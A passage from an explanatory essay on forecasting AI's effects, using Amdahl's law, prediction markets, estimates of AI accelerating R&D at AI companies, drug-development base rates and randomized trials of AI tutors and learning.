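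| By 1950 most power would come from splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen and recombining them | Wrong, and impossible |
| Drugs and vaccination would disappear in much less than a century, as doctors learned to use oxygen | Wrong. Antibiotics transformed medicine, and vaccination eradicated smallpox |

Russell's prediction about water is the most instructive because he knew the fact that refuted it. He wrote that recombining hydrogen and oxygen gives back the energy used to separate them. This means hydrogen can store power but can't be a source of it. He had learned from the electrician to distrust people who said things were impossible, and he seems to have extended that distrust to physics.

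Russell's belief in acceleration was more reasonable. If Gordon is right, American daily life changed very fast for another sixty-five years after the book came out. But you can't predict from a faster pace which inventions will arrive, and Russell used acceleration to support whichever ones he liked. He also expected great moral improvement, and thought that modern generals were already far more humane than Napoleon's. As evidence he mentioned that people had complained about the British camps for civilians in the recent war in South Africa, and he thought such complaints would have baffled the Duke of Wellington. But more than 20,000 people, most of them children, had died in those camps, and the First World War began nine years after the book was published.

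Extrapolating acceleration is risky even with good data. Suppose a quantity takes four months to double, and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4, 3.6 and 3.24 months, and so on. These times add up to no more than 40 months, however many doublings there are, so the forecast becomes infinite at 40 months. If the doubling time stayed at four months, the quantity would have grown about a thousandfold by then. A 10 per cent reduction per doubling is too small to see in a few noisy measurements, so the data can barely distinguish between these two forecasts.

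The scenario *AI 2027* included an accelerating curve of this kind for METR's measure. In August 2025, a reader in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that the curve reached an 80 per cent horizon of four hours by the end of the year, about ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes, and did not see how any model could get there in time. The reader was right, as the record was still only 1.5 hours the following April, and even the surprising result in May was below four. But growth over those months was faster than the long-run seven-month trend, so someone who rejected the accelerating curve in favour of that trend would have underestimated progress.

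The market on P versus NP is a more recent case. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. After the Riemann proof, the market's probability that the question would be settled by the end of 2027 jumped from 5 per cent to more than 50, which moved the odds from 19 to 1 against to about even. Bettors were treating the week's news as about 19 times as likely if P versus NP is solved by then as if it isn't.

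This factor is very large but not absurd. Hardly anyone had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. The chance of a proof might have been 2 or 3 per cent if AI were progressing as slowly as most forecasters had thought, but could easily have been 40 per cent if P versus NP is about to be solved. The bettors may also have known things that others didn't. The writer Patrick McKenzie, who drew attention to the price, said he had placed no bets, partly because he doubted that his private sources were better than other traders'.

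The prices are easier to fault when compared with each other. If every 37 days brought the same 16 per cent chance that the market gave to the last 37 days of 2026, the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 would be about 85 per cent, far above the market's figure. At a constant rate, a 50 per cent chance by the end of 2027 implies only about 6 per cent for the first 37 days. Mowshowitz thought the price for 2026 was too high and the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low, but had no firm view on 2028. If he is right, bettors raised the odds too much for the next few weeks and too little for the next decade. The problem was still unsolved on 27 November, according to EconoTimes' *K33* (2026).

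## Forecasting AI's effects on research and learning

Predicting a single event, such as a proof that settles P versus NP, is easier than predicting how much AI will speed up medical progress or increase children's learning. Research and schooling involve many steps, and AI speeds up some of them far more than others.

### Why a faster step may save little time

Suppose a scientist's project takes ten weeks, with six spent writing code and analysing data and four spent waiting for laboratory results. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times as fast, they take 0.6 weeks and the whole project takes 4.6. The project is then only about 2.2 times as fast, because the wait for laboratory results still takes four weeks.

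In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the total speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the slow part of a calculation limits the overall gain from faster hardware. However large *s* becomes, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*), which is 2.5 in the example. Making the coding a hundred times faster instead of ten would save only about another half-week. But if AI could also speed up half of the laboratory work tenfold, *p* would be 0.8 and the project would be 3.6 times as fast. A forecaster therefore usually learns more from asking how much of the work AI can speed up than how fast it does its part.

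The formula treats *p* as fixed, but AI keeps taking on new tasks. People can also drop steps, for example when a simulation becomes accurate enough to replace an experiment. But AI also creates new work. If the scientist must spend a week checking the AI's analysis, the project takes 5.6 weeks and the speed-up falls to 1.8.

The formula also assumes that doing more of one step can't make up for doing less of another, but a scientist with unlimited analysis might choose experiments better and need fewer of them. It measures how long one project takes, not how many projects a laboratory can run at once or how good they are.

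### Research inside the AI companies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. If AI could do only the engineering, research would soon limit the pace of progress. But research is largely a series of decisions about what to do next, and AI is improving at those too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic tested Claude at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of next step compared favourably with the human researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026.

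In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Both estimates are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the company was using its own product to assess itself.

If AI had helped with only that 26 per cent, then even doing it instantly would have made the company just 1.35 times as fast. But an outside investigation by METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, found a larger acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR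 Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous nineteen months, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

Taken literally, that guess means AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. By the formula, it must have sped up at least 42 per cent of the work. This is most likely higher than the 26 per cent because Claude also helps with work that people lead, which the 26 per cent leaves out. The other possibility is that the index overstates the speed-up. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes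 that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Readers can't settle the question themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster researchers must be working if the pace of AI progress has really doubled. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find ways to get more out of it. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the researchers' contribution has to more than double for total progress to double. For example, if they used to supply half of the growth, they must now supply three times as much as before. Cotra estimates that their contribution must have grown by a factor of 2 to 3.

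Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so that output grows with the square root of each. Tripling output without more computers then takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Since the easiest improvements have already been made, she thinks the figure may now be about ten. Anthropic's staff report about twelve.

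This model puts no limit on the gain, whereas Amdahl's law would cap it at a factor of two if researchers' labour were half of the work. Which one applies depends on how far faster thinking can make up for a shortage of computers, and people who have studied this disagree widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers working five times as fast would double progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the fourfold productivity gain it then observed.

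The staff's figure of twelve is weak support for Cotra's ten, because people judge their own speed badly. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker and colleagues at METR gave 16 programmers 246 tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but the programmers thought afterwards that it had made them 20 per cent faster. Today's models are far better, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but nothing suggests that people have become better at judging their own speed.

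By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, though AI had automated some components. According to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026), AI wrote most of the production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

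Both findings about Google could be true because, by Amdahl's law, automating coding saves little time overall if most of the time goes to deciding and checking. Seven weeks later, the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, as Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. Three more Gemini 4 models had come out by then, so AI's contribution may have changed. The two statements also had different purposes, since a safety report is more reassuring if it finds no acceleration, and an executive talking to a newspaper benefits from making his company sound ahead.

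Forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up than METR found. Ryan Greenblatt, who has written in detail about AI timelines, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The expert panel also underestimated progress in programming. In late 2025, its median expert thought the best AI would solve 33 per cent of the problems on a hard coding test by the end of 2030, but a model did so soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The model solved five problems out of fifteen, so luck could have changed the score considerably, but an error of five years is large.

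A curve fitted to two of Anthropic's self-assessments deserves little weight, and relying on one could easily lead forecasters to overcorrect for underestimating progress. If Claude led 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August, an S-curve through those points passes 50 per cent before the end of October 2026. Todd's extrapolation of the company's data, which Mowshowitz quotes, has Claude leading the research only by the middle of 2027.

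### Proofs take a day to check, and drugs take ten years

Mathematics is close to the best case for AI. A proof needs no laboratory, and a program such as Lean can check it, so an AI system can make repeated attempts at the speed of a computer. Independent mathematicians confirmed the Riemann proof a day after it was announced. People are still slow to understand a proof 17 million lines long, but scientists can use the theorem before anyone has finished doing so.

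Drug development is near the other extreme. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, published in 2021 by the industry group BIO and two partners, found that approved drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from their first human trial to approval. If the work before that takes another five years and AI makes it ten times faster, the total falls from 15.5 years to 11, a speed-up of 1.4 times. Even if AI made the earlier work instant, the speed-up would be less than 1.5 times unless trials and approval also became faster.

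The larger gain would come from better drugs. In BIO's figures, only 7.9 per cent of the drugs that enter human trials reach the market. Phase II, the first serious test of whether a drug works, has the lowest pass rate of any stage, 28.9 per cent. If AI raised that to 45 per cent, the overall rate would rise to 12.3 per cent. Companies would get over 50 per cent more drugs from the same trials, even if no step became faster. There is little evidence on whether AI does this. Some members of the expert panel pointed out that drugs found with AI had done unusually well in Phase I, which mainly tests safety. Others replied that the advantage disappeared in Phase II.

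Trials can also be shortened if people want it badly enough. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020 and had emergency authorisation in the United States eleven months later. Governments paid for manufacturing in advance, and the company overlapped trial phases that normally follow one another. A forecaster in 2019 who assumed a vaccine had to take ten years would have been badly wrong. But design took only two days of the eleven months, so cutting it to two minutes would have saved almost no time.

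In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panel what share of the sales of recently approved American drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI.

| Forecast for | Median expert | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.6% | Similar |
| 2030 | 5% | Similar |
| 2040 | 25% | Public 15%, superforecasters 45% |

The forecast for 2030 is easier to judge than most forecasts about AI, because any drug on sale by then has almost certainly entered human trials already. Some people doubted it partly because no AI-discovered drug seemed to have started Phase III, the last and largest stage of trials. Then, in September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced in "Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3..." that it had begun a Phase III trial of rentosertib, an AI-discovered drug for lung scarring. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. By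 BIO's base rates, a drug that starts Phase III has about a 52 per cent chance of approval. Rentosertib therefore has roughly even odds of reaching the market around 2030, so the forecast of 5 per cent of sales looks a little high unless other drugs count as well.

The panel disagreed about what "AI-discovered" means. If AI becomes a standard tool, almost every new drug will be AI-discovered in some sense, and a forecast of 45 per cent for 2040 could come true without patients getting better medicines any sooner. Superforecasters are usually more cautious than experts about AI, but here they may have interpreted the term more broadly.

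### More papers and harder ideas

Even a large speed-up in research may only keep progress going at its current rate. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues (2020) divided the growth that research produces by the number of researchers it takes. They found that to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

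On that estimate, a tool that gave every researcher a one-time doubling in output would offset 13 years of ideas getting harder to find. Growth would jump and then slowly sink back. For the acceleration to last, AI would have to keep improving or add a growing number of AI researchers. Cotra applies the same argument to AI research when she allows for the easiest improvements having already been made.

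Part of the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found comes from measuring progress in percentages. Going from a thousand transistors to two thousand counts the same as going from a billion to two billion. Counting the transistors added instead would show researchers to be more productive than ever. Percentages are the right measure for forecasting income, because people mean a percentage when they talk about economic growth.

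The number of papers is a worse measure, although it is the easiest to collect. LEAP asked what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would be "AI-engaged" in 2030, based on their abstracts. The share was about 3 per cent in 2022, and the median expert expected about 30. The share would then double every 2.4 years, whereas since 1985 it had taken almost ten years to double on average. The public expected 21 per cent. A tenth of the experts expected less than 10 per cent and another tenth more than 70. Some gave low forecasts because they thought AI would become so ordinary that nobody would mention it in an abstract, as nobody now mentions using a computer.

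This forecast is about adoption, which can rise without much effect on what scientists discover. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed 41 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't. Research that used AI covered a range of topics nearly 5 per cent narrower. Scientists who take up AI may have been more productive anyway, so the tool may not account for all of the threefold difference.

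More papers also mean more reading. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before journals review them, limited each person to two submissions a month. In "Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI" (October 2026), it called the limit a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose in October, to 42,152, Times Higher Education reported in "Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap" (November 2026). The limit affects only the most prolific authors, so it could do little if most of the growth came from many people each writing slightly more.

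In the formula's terms, writing has become much faster but moderating has not. The simple calculation leaves out the new work of moderation, which falls on people who didn't choose to use the tool.

### Can AI predict the next discoveries?

If AI could predict which lines of research will succeed, laboratories could skip many of the others, which might save more than speeding up any single step. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can make such predictions. Their test, CUSP, turns 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions about whether, how and when each would happen. They asked six AI models these questions and scored them on results that came out after the models' training data ended.

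The models were fairly good at predicting how a problem would be solved. Given four possible approaches, the best model, GPT-5.4, picked the one that worked 79 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Without options, it proposed plausible methods, but they scored only 3.3 on a scale of 0 to 10 for similarity to what the scientists did.

On yes-or-no questions about whether a result would appear, all six models were close to chance, and GPT-5.4 was right 49 per cent of the time. Always answering "no" would have scored 57 per cent. One question was whether a certain type of opioid would be shown to strengthen pain relief in mice without worsening the effects on breathing. GPT-5.4 answered no, on the grounds that such a specific finding was unlikely. When asked about a false version, in which the drug did not strengthen pain relief, it answered yes.

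These questions are hard because the false versions differ from the truth by a detail that only the experiment could reveal, so a scientist in the field might do little better than the models. A low score is good evidence that the models can't predict results, but a laboratory deciding where to spend money has to answer broader questions, such as whether a whole approach is promising.

Every model also dated the advances too late on average, GPT-5.4 by 9.5 months and the older GPT-4o by almost three years. Some of this error comes from the test's design, so it is unclear whether AI has inherited our habit of underestimating progress. CUSP includes only results that had appeared by March 2026, so, like Mullins's comparison of early and late forecasts, it leaves out the predictions most likely to have been too early. LLaMA 3.3 gave the best dates but did worst at choosing the right approach,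 so it may have named dates in the near future without any insight.

When Wu and colleagues let models search for material published before the models' training ended, their answers improved but still had large errors.

Ai2's *PreScience* (2026) describes a second test, built from about 100,000 papers on AI. Given a team of researchers and the earlier work they drew on, GPT-5 had to write the abstract of their next paper. Its abstracts scored about 5.6 out of 10 for similarity to the real ones. A rule that counted how often two people had already published together predicted future collaborations better than every more complicated method. The researchers also simulated a year of AI research, adding each month's generated papers to the literature for the next. The simulated papers grew more alike over time and were less varied than the real papers from the same period. Highly cited papers,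 which funders would most like to know about, were the hardest to forecast.

The strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of those in either study, so they would probably score higher. However, better reasoning alone may not be enough. In the CUSP study, GPT-5.4's proposals were far more detailed than GPT-4o's, but their score for resemblance to the real solutions rose only from 2.2 to 3.3.

### What an AI tutor can do

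In research, only the result matters, so a scientist loses nothing by letting a machine do the arithmetic, but homework is valuable only for what the pupil learns by doing it. AI can make an essay a hundred times faster to write, and the formula would correctly show an enormous saving of time, even though the pupil was meant to spend that time learning.

Trials therefore have to test pupils afterwards without the tool. In the most striking success, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught two lessons to 194 physics students at Harvard. For the first lesson, half the students used an AI tutor at home while the others attended a class built around problems and discussion. The groups swapped for the second. With the tutor, students learned about twice as much, a gain of 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations depending on the calculation, and typically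 spent 49 minutes instead of an hour. The teachers had written out the solution to each problem for the AI and told it to give one step at a time.

This trial shows that an AI tutor can beat good teaching under excellent conditions. It covered two lessons with Harvard students and tested them straight afterwards.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports a World Bank trial run under harder conditions. Secondary-school pupils in Nigeria practised English with Microsoft's Copilot after school for six weeks, guided by teachers. They scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than pupils randomly assigned to a control group. The control group got no extra lessons, so the result combines the effect of AI with that of extra study and attention. The gain is also smaller than the average of 0.37 in trials of human tutoring, though a chatbot costs much less.

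A third trial compared AI with human tutors. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi studied 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Some pupils exchanged messages with a human tutor. For others, the AI drafted the messages and a human tutor approved them, making little or no change to 76 per cent. Pupils helped by the AI then solved 66.2 per cent of first problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 per cent for those with human tutors alone. With so few pupils, the true difference could easily be smaller, but the AI was clearly not much worse than the human tutors.

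### What students retain

Students can learn less when AI gives them answers instead of teaching them. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) divided nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school into three groups for maths practice. One group used an ordinary chatbot, another used a version that gave hints that teachers had prepared, and the third had only books and notes. During practice, the chatbot group did 48 per cent better than the third group, and the hint group did 127 per cent better. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the third group. The hint group scored about the same as the third, despite its much better practice results.

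Many pupils in the chatbot group had simply asked for the answers, and they did not notice that they had learned less. A school that judged the tool by homework marks, or by asking pupils how it was going, would have concluded that it worked.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the same trade-off in adults. In the study, 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and the assistant did not save a significant amount of time. People who asked it for explanations did much better than those who let it write the code. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

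Few trials run long enough to measure how much people retain. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), André Barcaui had 120 Brazilian undergraduates study a topic with or without ChatGPT, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had used ChatGPT scored 57.5 per cent, compared with 68.5 per cent for the rest. About 30 per cent of the students didn't take the test, which weakens the comparison.

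The wider literature supports the distinction between explaining and answering, but less firmly than these trials suggest. In November 2026, Education Week described a Stanford review in "Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple". Out of 1,686 papers, the reviewers found only 52 that could test cause and effect, so forecasters can't use most of the papers to judge whether AI helps students learn. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did their work, yet neither use helped consistently.

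### What schools permit

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers everyone, according to Education Week's "AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?" (September 2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists education systems among the institutions struggling to keep pace with AI.

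These bans are weak evidence of what AI tutors can do, and a forecaster shouldn't assume they will last. New York blocked ChatGPT on its school networks in January 2023 and lifted the block four months later. The bans also cover only what schools control. A district could end up stopping the supervised use that helped in Britain and Nigeria, while pupils with phones still ask a chatbot for the answers at home, which is the use that did harm in Turkey. Teachers who want a ban have a case too, since they can see whether a child is working in class but can't enforce good habits at home.

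Even where schools allow an AI tutor, most pupils may barely use it. Laurence Holt's *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024) looked at the evidence for several popular maths programs that predate AI chatbots. Their good results came from pupils who used them for the recommended time each week, only about 5 per cent of pupils with access.

A forecast for a whole country has to multiply an AI tutor's effect by the share of schools that allow it and the share of their pupils who use it properly. Suppose the tutor raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations among pupils who use it properly, 40 per cent of schools allow it, and 5 per cent of pupils in those schools use it as intended. The average gain is 0.006 standard deviations, far too small to see in national test results. If a third of those pupils used it properly, the gain would be 0.04, which is still small but nearly seven times as large, without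 any improvement in the tutor. Doubling the tutor's effect would only double the gain. As with older teaching machines, the best place to look for a change in what children learn is therefore how schools arrange their time, and a forecaster who follows only the tutor's test scores will miss that change.
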